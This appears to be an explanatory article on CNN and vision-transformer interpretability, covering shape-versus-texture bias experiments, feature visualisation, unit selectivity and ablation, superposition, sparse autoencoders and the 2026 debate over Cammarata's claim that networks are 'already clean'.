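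In AlexNet's convolutional layers, the classifiers identified the shape for 77.9% of images and the texture for 65.6%. In ResNet-50, just before the final pooling step, they identified the shape for 66.2% and the texture for 80.9%. Yet the same ResNet-50, trained with centre crops, assigned only 16.3% of images to the shape's class. Much of the available shape information evidently did not determine the network's output.

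Some of the shape information disappeared close to the output. The classifiers became less accurate at identifying shape across AlexNet's fully connected layers and after ResNet-50's final pooling. That pooling step averages each feature map into one number, which discards the positions of the features in it, as a Gram matrix does.

*Shape or Texture* (2021) estimated what share of a layer's units encode shape and what share encode texture. In AlexNet's first convolutional layer, the estimates were 17.0% for shape and 35.0% for texture. In the second, they were 20.7% and 27.2%. Training on Stylized-ImageNet barely changed these figures but increased the share for shape in later layers. The high share for texture in the first layer does not fit a hierarchy in which edges come before textures, though the measure may count simple responses to fine contrast as texture.

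A lot of shape information can reach the end of an ordinary network. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) retrained only the last classification layer of ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50. The network then sorted black-and-white silhouettes into 70 classes with 92.9% accuracy. The earlier layers had not been trained on this task, so they must already have produced features that distinguish the silhouettes.

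These results show that a network can classify by texture and still retain some information about shape. They don't prove that late layers contain units for whole outlines, because the new classifier can use any combination of activations that predicts the class, and pieces of contour may be enough to distinguish a silhouette of a bottle from one of a horse.

### Suppressing one feature at a time

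In 2025, Burgert and colleagues made three objections to the cue-conflict experiment. First, the texture in an image often includes colour and pieces of shape. One image that combines a boat's shape with a chair's "texture" contains recognisable chair contours. Second, style transfer spreads the texture over the whole image, while the shape occupies only the object's part of it, so a network that adds up evidence from all positions receives more evidence for the texture's class. Third, people answered by clicking on icons that showed object outlines, which may have encouraged them to look for shapes.

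A control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues gives some support to the second objection. When they cut textures into the outline of an object and left the background white, the networks' preference for texture was weaker, although the researchers considered these images harder to interpret. In another control, relevant to the third objection, people told to ignore the shape and click on the texture's category still often chose the shape. But this group used the same icons, so the control does not show how much the icons mattered.

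Burgert and colleagues also had a more basic objection, that a preference between conflicting cues is not the same as reliance on one of them. An invented network shows the difference:

cat score = 3 × cat fur + 2 × cat contours

elephant score = 3 × elephant skin + 2 × elephant contours

Suppose a network adds 2 to a class's score when that class's shape is present and 3 when its texture is present. A cat-shaped image with elephant skin scores 2 for cat and 3 for elephant, so the network classifies it as an elephant. If we smooth away the fur in an ordinary photograph of a cat, the scores are 2 and 0, and the network still classifies it as a cat. A network can therefore have a strong texture bias when shape and texture conflict, yet rely little on texture to classify ordinary photographs.

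Burgert and colleagues measured reliance on each kind of feature by suppressing one kind at a time in 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories. They chose mainly photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. They used the 3 by 3 shuffle to suppress global shape and the 6 by 6 shuffle to suppress local shape. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale.

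Twenty people took part. Each saw only one version of any photograph, for a fifth of a second, and chose from a list of category names instead of icons. They could also answer "not clear". For the networks, Burgert and colleagues added up the probabilities of all ImageNet classes belonging to a category and counted an answer as correct if the right category's total was above 0.5.

They report relative accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered photographs divided by accuracy on the originals. A network that correctly classifies 90% of the originals and 45% of the altered versions has a relative accuracy of 0.5.

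| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| EfficientNet | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Vision transformer | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
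| CLIP vision transformer | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The basic ResNet-50 performed fairly well with smoothed textures and the coarse shuffle, but not with the fine shuffle. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, so the large difference between them under the fine shuffle must come from training. Modern training includes methods that cover or mix parts of images, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that these may prepare a network for shuffled squares. A better score may therefore partly reflect this practice rather than a broader understanding of objects. Newer training also doesn't always help, since EfficientNet did even worse than the basic ResNet-50.

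### What the fine shuffle measures

ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy on the shuffled photographs, which at first seems hard to explain if it relies on small patches. The photographs are 224 pixels wide, so each square of the 6 by 6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, slightly larger than the 33-pixel patches from which a BagNet can classify ImageNet fairly accurately.

Part of the answer is that most patches cross the borders between squares. Along one direction of the photograph, a 33-pixel patch has 192 possible positions, but only about 30 of them lie entirely within one of the six squares. In two dimensions, the share of intact patches is

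(30 / 192)² ≈ 0.02

or about 2%. For 17-pixel patches, the same calculation gives about 37%. The shuffle would therefore disrupt nearly all the evidence available to a BagNet with 33-pixel patches, even though each square is large enough to contain such a patch.

The collapse is therefore compatible with reliance on local features, but it does not show that those features are shapes. A border can cut through the contour of an ear or a stretch of fur, and in either case a unit whose receptive field crosses the border receives a combination of pixels that does not occur in the original photograph.

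The borders between shuffled squares also introduce false edges. In a control experiment, Burgert and colleagues shuffled a photograph, then copied only the narrow lines along the borders onto the original, leaving its squares in position. With an 8 by 8 grid, these lines alone reduced the basic ResNet-50's relative accuracy to 0.54, while the full shuffle reduced it to 0.07. With a 4 by 4 grid, the figures were 0.81 and 0.55. In both cases, the loss from the lines alone was more than two fifths of the loss from the full shuffle.

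Burgert and colleagues are right that the lines cannot explain the whole collapse. The lines also interrupt real contours, so some of their effect may come from lost shape. The evidence is clearer for the newer ConvNeXtV2. On the 8 by 8 grid, its relative accuracy was 0.91 with lines alone and 0.35 with the full shuffle, so most of its loss came from moving the squares. The main experiment used a 6 by 6 grid, for which there was no lines-only control.

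The treatments also differ in strength. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, the 6 by 6 shuffle reduced the measure of shape to 0.18 of its original value, while a bilateral filter with nearly the same settings as in the main experiment reduced the measure of texture only to 0.52. The network's relative accuracy was therefore 0.28 after a severe disruption of shape and 0.80 after a moderate reduction of texture. Stronger smoothing might have narrowed the difference, but it would also have damaged more contours.

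The method of counting answers also affects the results slightly. When Burgert and colleagues accepted the highest-scoring category without requiring a probability above 0.5, the basic ResNet-50's result for the fine shuffle rose from 0.28 to 0.36, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

People's relative accuracy of 0.76 shows that the shuffled photographs usually still contain enough information to name the object. The basic ResNet-50 failed to use much of that information. The collapse in its accuracy is good evidence that it depends on undisturbed structure over a few dozen pixels, but weaker evidence that this structure consists of contours rather than texture.

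### More classes and other kinds of image

Texture mattered more when Burgert and colleagues tested all 1000 ImageNet classes separately than when they used 16 broad categories. On average across the 1000 classes, the network kept 62% of its accuracy when texture was smoothed out and 24% when local shape was suppressed. Local shape still seemed more important in 88% of classes.

A likely reason is that ImageNet contains many similar classes, including many breeds of dog. A muzzle may be enough to tell a dog from a car, but coat pattern helps to tell breeds apart. The Chesapeake Bay retriever was among the classes that depended unusually strongly on texture. Corn, zebras, spider's webs and stone walls depended unusually little on local shape.

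Sawada and colleagues found something similar when they compared an ordinary ResNeXt-50 with a version whose filters covered wider areas, a change meant to favour shape. The version with wider filters was 3.1 percentage points more accurate on sketches and 2.1 points more accurate on silhouettes, but 26.5 points less accurate on dog breeds. Wider filters may also miss small contours, so the loss on dog breeds can't be attributed to texture alone.

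Burgert and colleagues extended their suppression method to other kinds of image. For these comparisons, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and accuracy on the original images counts as 1:

relative accuracy = (A_suppressed − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance)

ResNet-50's performance fell most under shuffling, averaged over five collections of everyday photographs. Removing colour did more harm on medical images than on everyday photographs, which makes sense where stains or skin colour matter for a diagnosis. The medical results varied, though, and removing colour had no such effect on a collection of greyscale chest X-rays. Networks depended much more on texture for aerial and satellite images, which is unsurprising because fields and residential areas look like repeating patterns from above.

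Burgert and colleagues also suppressed two features at once in the everyday photographs. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower when only texture remained and close to chance when only colour remained. This strengthens the evidence that networks depend on shape, but it has the same weaknesses as the earlier results because it uses the same shuffling and smoothing methods. They acknowledge that no treatment removes one feature completely while leaving the others untouched.

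### New tests in 2026

In 2026, Sawada and colleagues still described texture bias as well documented and did not discuss the suppression experiments. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, agreed with Burgert and colleagues that ResNet-50 does not rely strongly on texture, but criticised both the method Burgert and colleagues used and the original one.

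Kim and colleagues asked people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. People identified 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures. Convolutional networks choosing among all the ImageNet classes identified, on average, 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures. The networks therefore recognise neither cue in many of these images, and the usual ratio describes only the minority of cases in which they recognise one.

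Their alternative, REFINED-BIAS, shows shape and texture in separate images. The shape images are white contours on a black background. For the texture images, a program cuts patches from inside an object and rearranges them. It uses ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries and cheetahs.

The score takes account of where the correct class comes in the network's full ranking:

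sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1/rᵢ

Here N is the number of images and rᵢ is the rank of the correct class for image i. An image scores 1 if the correct class ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second and 1/100 if it ranks hundredth. Three images with these ranks would give a sensitivity of about 0.50. Kim and colleagues compute sensitivity separately for shape and texture, so a network can score well on both.

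ResNet-50's texture preference, its texture sensitivity divided by the sum of its shape and texture sensitivities, was 0.49. When measured with cue-conflict images, it was 0.77. Across 32 versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture.

However, the value of 0.49 depends on the choice of classes. Hourglasses might be especially easy for a network to recognise by shape and strawberries by texture, but that is little evidence of how it tells apart two breeds of dog. When Kim and colleagues included less distinctive classes, the results became mixed. They also judged their test partly by whether it gave the expected results for training methods meant to encourage shape use. It did better by that standard than Burgert and colleagues' measure, but the expectations might be wrong.

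Adversarial training tends to make feature visualisations look more natural. In tests with cue-conflict images, it also appeared to greatly increase networks' preference for shape. But in Kim and colleagues' test, it made no significant difference to that preference and did not increase sensitivity to either cue. These visualisations are therefore not good evidence that adversarially trained networks recognise objects by their overall shape.

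Networks trained to match images with text generally depend on shape more in these tests. Kim and colleagues found a significant preference for shape in all three OpenCLIP models they examined, whereas cue-conflict images gave a significant result for only one. CLIP also came closest to people in Burgert and colleagues' experiments. These tests examine the part of a vision-language model that processes images, so they do not measure whether a chatbot built on such a network gives shape-based answers to questions about a picture.

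### Arrangement of the whole object

Kim and colleagues' contour images contain both local and global shape, so a network could recognise a clock from its hands without using its outline. Doshi and colleagues' visual anagrams test global arrangement better, because both images in a pair consist of the same 16 tiles. ResNet-50 recognised both objects in 16.7% of pairs, compared with 77.8% for SigLIP.

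Training on stylised images greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. Adversarial training also raised shape bias without improving recognition of the anagrams. Across 86 networks, the correlation between shape bias and this score was 0.64, so the two are related but far from interchangeable. A network may rely more on contours or less on texture without becoming much better at using how an object's parts are arranged as a whole.

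Doshi and colleagues made the anagrams by asking an image generator for paintings with a simple black paint texture on a grey background. This style differs from ordinary photographs and may be unfamiliar to networks trained only on ImageNet, while those trained on images from the web may have been trained on many paintings. This could explain some of the difference between ResNet-50 and SigLIP, but it would not explain why networks with similar ImageNet training also differ.

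Doshi and colleagues then examined which images produced similar activations in each layer. Some pairs had the same tiles but showed different objects, such as a wolf and an elephant. Others had different tiles but showed the same kind of object, such as two wolves. A third group of pairs shared neither the tiles nor the kind of object.

In ResNet-50, images with the same tiles were the most similar pairs in every layer. In the last layer, two wolves made from different tiles were only slightly more alike than a wolf and an elephant made from different tiles. In EVA-CLIP, a transformer trained with text, as SigLIP was, shared tiles also mattered most in the early layers. Just past the middle, images of the same kind of object began to resemble each other more, and by the final layers sharing tiles made almost no difference.

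For ResNet-50, this fits the suppression results. The network kept 83% of its accuracy when nine large squares of a photograph were shuffled, so it can usually classify an object without the normal overall arrangement. It did much worse when the squares were small enough to break up structures a few dozen pixels wide. Units that respond to parts such as muzzles, ears and wheels, perhaps together with nearby texture, would explain this pattern better than units that require a whole dog or car.

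Such a network may still have whole-object units, because it could label a photograph with scrambled parts correctly without using them. But a late-layer visualisation that looks like a dog is weak evidence that the network depends on the dog's whole shape. The case for whole-object features is stronger in EVA-CLIP and similar transformers, whose final layers group images by the object that the tiles form together.

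## Whether a unit detects the one thing its picture shows

A unit whose optimised image looks like a dog may respond just as strongly to things the image doesn't show. As Feucht and Bau (2024) explain in *Neuron Interpretation*, the usual reason for studying units one at a time is that each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, so single units might represent meaningful variables for the layers above. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues wrote that researchers could hope to reverse-engineer the whole network if every unit were meaningful and the connections between units formed meaningful circuits. They already knew that not every unit was meaningful, and researchers have since disagreed about how many are and what the others do.

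### Several preferences behind one picture

Gradient ascent ends at a peak in the unit's response, and a unit can have several peaks. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 for a shopfront and 9 for shelves of vegetables. If every run from noise ends at a shopfront, the unit looks like a shopfront detector, and none of the pictures show that it also responds to vegetables. A run can also end at a blend of the two that resembles neither.

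Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, addressed this by changing where the optimisation starts. For a class unit, they sorted the training photographs of that class into ten groups by their activations in a late layer. They averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each group and started from this blurry average instead of noise. For the "grocery store" unit, some of the resulting pictures show a storefront and others show rows of produce. The method reveals responses that a single picture would hide, but each picture depends partly on the photographs used for its starting point, as a deconvnet picture does. The method also can't reveal a response to anything missing from those photographs.

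The 2017 article *Feature Visualization* starts from noise but optimises several images together, with a term that penalises similarity between them. In simplified form, the objective is

Σₐ L(xₐ) − λ Σₐ≠ᵦ cos(Gₐ, Gᵦ)

where L(xₐ) is the unit's response to image a, Gₐ is the Gram matrix of that image's activations in one layer, and cos is the cosine similarity. The same diversity term led Olah and colleagues to revise their dog's-head detector to a fur detector. For another unit, number 55 in InceptionV1's module mixed4e, it produced cats, foxes and cars.

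The varied pictures this method produces can include details that are compatible with a strong response but do not contribute to it. If a unit responds to an outline regardless of its colour, the program can satisfy the diversity term by drawing the outline once in red and once in blue. Olah and colleagues warned that the pressure for variety can also introduce unrelated details, such as eyes.

### A lighthouse unit under three measures

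Even a complete set of peaks describes only a unit's strongest responses. Researchers can also measure how well the unit separates one kind of object from everything else, and how the network changes when the unit is removed. A hypothetical example shows how much the answers can differ. ImageNet has 50,000 validation photographs, with 50 in each class, such as lighthouses.

| Activation | Lighthouses | Other photographs |
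|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 2,500 |
| 0 | 25 | 47,450 |

The nine photographs that activate this unit most all show lighthouses, so a gallery would present it as a lighthouse detector. A common index of selectivity agrees. It compares the unit's average activation for its preferred class with its average for all other photographs:

selectivity = (μ_class − μ_other) / (μ_class + μ_other)

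Here the averages are 2.8 and 0.2, which gives 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the unit is a poor detector. It does not activate at all for half of the 50 lighthouses, and only 1% of the 2,525 photographs that activate it show a lighthouse. Counting only activations above 4 removes the false alarms but leaves just 10 of the lighthouses.

These numbers don't measure whether the network needs the unit to recognise lighthouses. Other units may carry the same information, in which case deleting this one would change little. The unit might also contribute more to the "pier" score than to the "lighthouse" score.

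### Overlap with labelled regions

Network Dissection compares a unit's activation map with outlines that people have drawn, rather than relying on judgements by eye. Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced the method in *Network Dissection* (2017), using about 63,000 images in which people had labelled 1197 colours, materials, textures, parts, objects and scenes.

For each unit, the program finds the activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. It enlarges the unit's map to the size of the image and marks the region above this level. Then it compares the marked regions with the labelled regions for every concept:

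overlap = Σ |M ∩ C| / Σ |M ∪ C|

M is the marked region in an image and C is the region labelled with the concept. The sums run over the images. The unit counts as a detector for the concept with the highest overlap if that overlap exceeds 0.04.

If the marked and labelled regions have the same total area, a unit can reach the overlap threshold of 0.04 with less than 8% of its marked area on the concept. But high scores are impossible for common concepts, because only the top 0.5% of positions are marked. If a concept covers 5% of the labelled images, a unit whose marked area lies entirely on the concept still cannot score more than 0.1. Reaching the threshold therefore shows an association well above chance, which is less than the word "detector" implies.

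With this measure, Bau and colleagues found a progression in AlexNet. Colour and texture detectors dominated the first two layers, while the fifth had more detectors for objects and parts. This is better evidence for the familiar order than a gallery of optimised images, because it comes from labelled photographs. However, it shows a shift in proportions, and the late layers still contain texture detectors. For fifth-layer units that people could describe consistently, raters accepted the program's label 71% of the time and another person's label 91% of the time.

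Bau and colleagues also tested whether individual units matter by replacing the fifth layer's units with random mixtures of them, using a rotation that loses no information. A classifier could do as well with the mixtures, but about 80% fewer distinct concepts had a detector. Training therefore seems to align single units, at least partly, with things people can name, which would be surprising if features lay in arbitrary directions across the layer.

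### Hits and false alarms

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied stricter measures in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs trained to identify objects or scenes?*. They compared several ways of measuring selectivity on a large set of AlexNet units, including the share of a unit's strongest responses that belong to one class, people's interpretations of optimised images, and the index above. They then computed hit rates and false-alarm rates, as one would for a medical test.

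The measures disagreed, and both the index of averages and the measure based only on the strongest responses gave misleadingly high estimates of selectivity. The most selective units missed many images of their supposed object, responded to many images of other things, or did both. Gale and colleagues repeated the analysis on units in VGG-16 and InceptionV1 that earlier work had described as object detectors, and again found low hit rates and high false-alarm rates. They concluded that image classifiers do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

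I think that conclusion depends on a demanding sense of "detector". ImageNet has more than a hundred classes of dog, so a perfect dog-face unit would be a poor detector of any single breed. A wheel unit would likewise give false alarms for every vehicle except the intended one. This defence fails when the supposed concept has its own labels, as buses and lamps do, and low hit rates then count heavily against calling the unit a bus or lamp detector. Network Dissection does not contradict these results, since a unit can overlap with buses far more than chance and still miss most of them.

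### Removing units

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that units selective for a class were no more important to classification than other units. They deleted units one at a time and measured the fall in accuracy, in networks ranging from a small digit classifier with two hidden layers to a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. If classification depended mainly on selective units, deleting them should have reduced accuracy the most, but a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much accuracy fell.

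Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) confirmed this in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, but pointed out that overall accuracy hides the effect on particular classes. In a network with 365 scene classes, if deleting a unit lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points for one class and leaves the rest alone, overall accuracy falls by only 0.08 points. When Zhou and colleagues measured each class separately, they found that deleting a single unit seriously reduced accuracy for some classes, and that selectivity was a good predictor of which units mattered to a class.

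In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested how well a VGG-16 trained to recognise scenes could tell ski resorts from other places. Its accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing the four most important of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer lowered accuracy to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 lowered it close to 50%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only a few points. *What One Neuron Knows*, a newsletter summary of this work, adds that imperceptible changes to an image could alter the responses of a few key units and so cause predictable mistakes.

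These results are reasonably consistent, since a small group of units can be crucial for one class even if no single unit is crucial for the whole network. But the units that matter for ski resorts may respond to snow, mountains or trees, which also occur in many other scenes, rather than to ski resorts as such. Deleting these units would harm the network's recognition of ski resorts as much as deleting units that responded only to ski resorts.

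### The cat and car unit

A unit with many false alarms might be responding to a broader category than its name suggests, but this did not seem to be true of unit 55 in mixed4e. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues reported that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They considered whether these had something in common and rejected the idea. The visualisations showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which looked like separate preferences. They used the term "polysemantic" for units that respond strongly to several apparently unrelated things.

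In Olah and colleagues' second example, a unit in mixed4c combined windows, car bodies and wheels, and appeared to detect cars. Its largest weights to the next module went to several units that otherwise seemed to detect dogs, rather than to a comparable car unit. The network had already built a good car detector, so this mixing did not come from a failure to distinguish cars from dogs. Olah and colleagues suggested that the sharing, which they called superposition, let the network use fewer units. A photograph seldom shows a car and a dog in the same place, so the dog units could also carry the car signal, and a later layer could recover it from the combination.

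The observation that a unit responds to both cats and cars is easy to confuse with superposition, which is one possible explanation for it. Under superposition, the mixture is arbitrary, and things share a unit because of convenience rather than any likeness between them.

### Three features in two units

The hypothesis is appealing partly because units in combination can represent more concepts than there are units. As Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains for lay readers, a network with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts if each neuron represented only one. In this invented example, two units represent three features.

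| Image contains | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Cat | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 1 |

Unit 1 responds equally to dogs and cars, and unit 2 to cats and cars, so both are polysemantic. Three units in the next layer can nevertheless separate the features:

dog = max(0, u₁ − u₂)

cat = max(0, u₂ − u₁)

car = max(0, u₁ + u₂ − 1)

where u₁ and u₂ are the two activations. For a dog, these give 1, 0 and 0. For a car, they give 0, 0 and 1. The arrangement fails when a photograph contains both a dog and a cat. Both units then have the value 1, and the next layer detects a car and neither animal. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only if the features rarely occur together, or if mistakes of this kind cost less than doing without a feature.

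In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that small networks learn arrangements like this. They trained networks to pass five features through two units and then reconstruct them. When all five features were usually present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks stored all five, with some interference between them. Superposition can therefore arise from ordinary training. The toy networks do not show how much superposition occurs in an image classifier, where the features are unknown and related to one another.

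In a gallery, the picture of unit 1 could show a dog, a car or a blend of the two, depending on where the optimisation started, and none of these would describe the unit's role. No unit in this layer is a car detector, although the layer contains usable information about cars.

### What sparse autoencoders find

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such features from a layer's activations. It turns the activations x into a longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then uses f to rebuild x:

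f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Training adjusts W, b, D and c to keep this quantity small on many images:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the reconstructed activations. The second penalises feature activity, which pushes the autoencoder to represent each image with few features. Each column of D is the pattern of unit activations for one feature, usually scaled to length 1.

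In the example with two units, the car's activations are (1, 1). If the autoencoder represents them as a dog plus a cat, the penalty in the second term is 1 + 1 = 2. If it learns a separate feature that points halfway between the two units, the penalty is only about 1.41. It therefore learns a separate feature for cars, which is correct here. But suppose that the training photographs contained no cars and that (1, 1) arose only from photographs of a dog with a cat. A third feature would still give the smaller penalty, although the layer has only two features. A sparse autoencoder can thus discover a combination that the network uses, or create a feature for a combination that merely occurs often.

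Gorton's 2024 study of InceptionV1's early layers, which found some of the missing curve detectors, also reported that autoencoders split some polysemantic units into features that each respond to a narrower range of things. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, examined the later modules mixed4a to mixed4e, which include the cat and car unit. Each module has several branches, with filters of different widths. In each module, Bozoukov found examples of related features gathering in the same branch, particularly the branch with 5 by 5 filters. There would be little reason to expect this if features lay across the units in no particular order.

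Researchers have since applied the method widely to vision transformers. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, found that autoencoder features in CLIP respond to more uniform sets of images than CLIP's own units do. This agrees with the study of three vision transformers in which non-specialists found autoencoder features easier to interpret than units at every depth. Pach, Karthik and colleagues also found that altering single features in CLIP changed what LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, wrote about a picture. This is evidence that the features affect behaviour, which a set of similar-looking photographs could not provide.

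The autoencoder's features are easier to describe, but that doesn't prove the network computes with them. Training pushes the autoencoder towards sparse features, which tend to be easy to name whether or not any later layer uses them separately.

### Cammarata withdraws both examples

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that both examples from *Zoom In* were mistakes. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Cammarata calls the essay informal and a "working hypothesis", but its main claim is the sweeping one that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, and that the model's late layers were confusing because of an outdated architecture and weak visualisation tools.

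According to DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, Cammarata re-examined the photographs that activate unit 55, along with the unit's connections to the layers before and after it. The common factor appeared to be a sharp V shape that opens outwards. Cat faces and car fronts have it, and so do fox faces and some rising flames and jets of water. Soft, round shapes lower the unit's activation.

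A second Chinese report, Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes the change in method. ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, and optimising only for the highest activation tends to add whiskers and fur that have little to do with the unit. Cammarata's group adjusted the regularisers so that the optimised images activate the network more like real photographs do. They also studied what suppresses each unit, since its weighted sum can fall well below zero before the rectifier removes the negative part. A proposed description of a unit then has to account for both what activates it and what suppresses it.

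The V shape is a more specific proposal than "cats and cars", and the flames and water jets are good evidence for it because they belong to neither category. But a patient observer will probably find, after the fact, some contour shared by any two sets of photographs. An experiment like those on the curve detectors would be more convincing. It would compare the unit's responses to plain drawn Vs of varying angle and sharpness with its responses to round-faced cats and blunt-fronted cars. Neither DeepTech nor Leiphone describes such an experiment for this unit. If drawn Vs activated it about as strongly as cats do, the "cats and cars" interpretation would be very hard to defend.

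The argument about the car feature depends instead on the weights. In the example with two units, the combination (1, 1) is useful only because a later unit computes u₁ + u₂ − 1. Cammarata reports that no later unit in InceptionV1 recovers the car feature from the supposed dog units in this way. According to Leiphone, the group traced and cut connections, then reinterpreted these units as detecting objects that face the camera and look symmetrical. Both cars and dogs can fit that description. The car signal passes through these units to circuits for cars and for dogs.

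This criticism addresses the weakest part of the original case, which identified a place where a feature might be hidden but did not show the network retrieving it. Cammarata recalls never seeing another such circuit and knows of no published one with the right form. Proving that nothing retrieves a signal is difficult, since several later units could each recover part of it through small weights. Still, anyone who claims that a network stores a feature in superposition should show where the network retrieves it.

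### The retrained networks

Cammarata also trained new networks. In the original InceptionV1, almost no unit in the last layer before the class scores was easy to interpret, and Leiphone gives the older estimate as about 5%. Cammarata then made what the essay calls ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing the training data or the size of the network. DeepTech says the improved network is built like ConvNeXt, with residual connections. In its last layer, 99% to 100% of units were "easily interpretable".

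Cammarata trained versions of this network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. Units in the smaller networks covered coarser concepts, rather than the more arbitrary mixtures that would be expected if superposition were the response to a shortage of units. For example, a small network might have one unit for many kinds of car, while a larger one might have separate units for particular kinds.

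A harsher test shrank mixed3b, the module with the curve detectors, from 480 units to 10. InceptionV1 has no skip connections, so everything the later layers receive passes through those ten units. Leiphone reports that all ten were interpretable after training from scratch. One responded to curves and loops in general, replacing the original ten curve detectors, and two others responded to various kinds of circles.

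The result is striking, but I doubt it is a fair test of superposition. Curves occur in nearly every photograph, often several at a time, and the toy networks stored extra features only when those features were usually absent. With features as common as curves, the theory also predicts that a small network will keep the most useful ones and drop or merge the others. A fairer test would shrink a later layer that has to represent rare objects such as lighthouses and tench. The comparison of networks of different sizes comes closer to this, since the smaller ones were smaller throughout.

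Cammarata's alternative explanation for mixed units, recursive generalisation, is that during training a unit extends its response to things related to those it already detects, and then to things related to those. Leiphone gives the example of a unit that begins by detecting yellow rapeseed flowers. Its response might spread to other yellow things, to round shapes and to dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would call the unit polysemantic, although every step made sense. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 architecture, followed its least legible units through training and found that their responses spread in this way.

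A long enough chain of resemblances can connect almost anything, so explaining a unit's mixed preferences this way is informative only if some mixtures would count against the explanation. One such case would be a unit that acquires a second preference with no intermediate steps. Tracking units during training can reveal these cases, so it provides better evidence than a plausible story about a finished unit.

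The figure of 99% to 100% rests on the researchers' judgement of what is easy to interpret, and the essay's summary gives no test or threshold for this. Cammarata says that similar figures for language models change with how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as "one thing", and regards a single score as only a rough guide. For language models, DeepTech reports a prediction test on 200 randomly chosen units. New examples written from a unit's description activated it strongly 76% of the time, while similar examples that should not have activated it did so strongly 11% of the time. The same test with new photographs would provide much stronger evidence for the vision claim.

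Zimmermann and colleagues, however, found in their prediction tests that newer networks were no easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Those tests sampled units from many layers and used sets of extreme photographs, while Cammarata's figure comes from a last layer studied with better tools. Both results could be right, but anyone claiming that modern vision networks are clean in general would have to explain the difference.

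### Objections to the essay

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the reactions that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability.

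Hilton and Nanda mainly discuss interpretability as a whole and its progress on the largest models. Everything they say is compatible with unit 55 detecting a V. Potts's objection bears more directly on the vision results, and the essay partly concedes it by calling itself a working hypothesis. Cammarata also acknowledged that some people had taken the claims too far and that it is still an open question how much combinations of units matter.

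The follow-up studies so far concern language models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that most neurons have one function or one that clearly dominates. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. However, inneratom-ai (2026) found in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that larger models need more neurons for each piece of text they process.

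DeepTech adds that superposition still has theoretical and experimental support without the two lost examples. That seems right. The essay weakens the case that superposition explains InceptionV1, but the toy networks still learn it, and a network trained on different data might too.

### Reading late layers under each view

If superposition is common in late layers, a network may well represent whole objects, but looking at pictures of individual units is the wrong way to find them. A picture of a dog would show only one of the features its unit responds to, and the layer's car feature might not appear in any unit's picture. Any object detectors would be combinations of units. Researchers would have to find these combinations with a sparse autoencoder or a similar tool, and then show that later layers use them.

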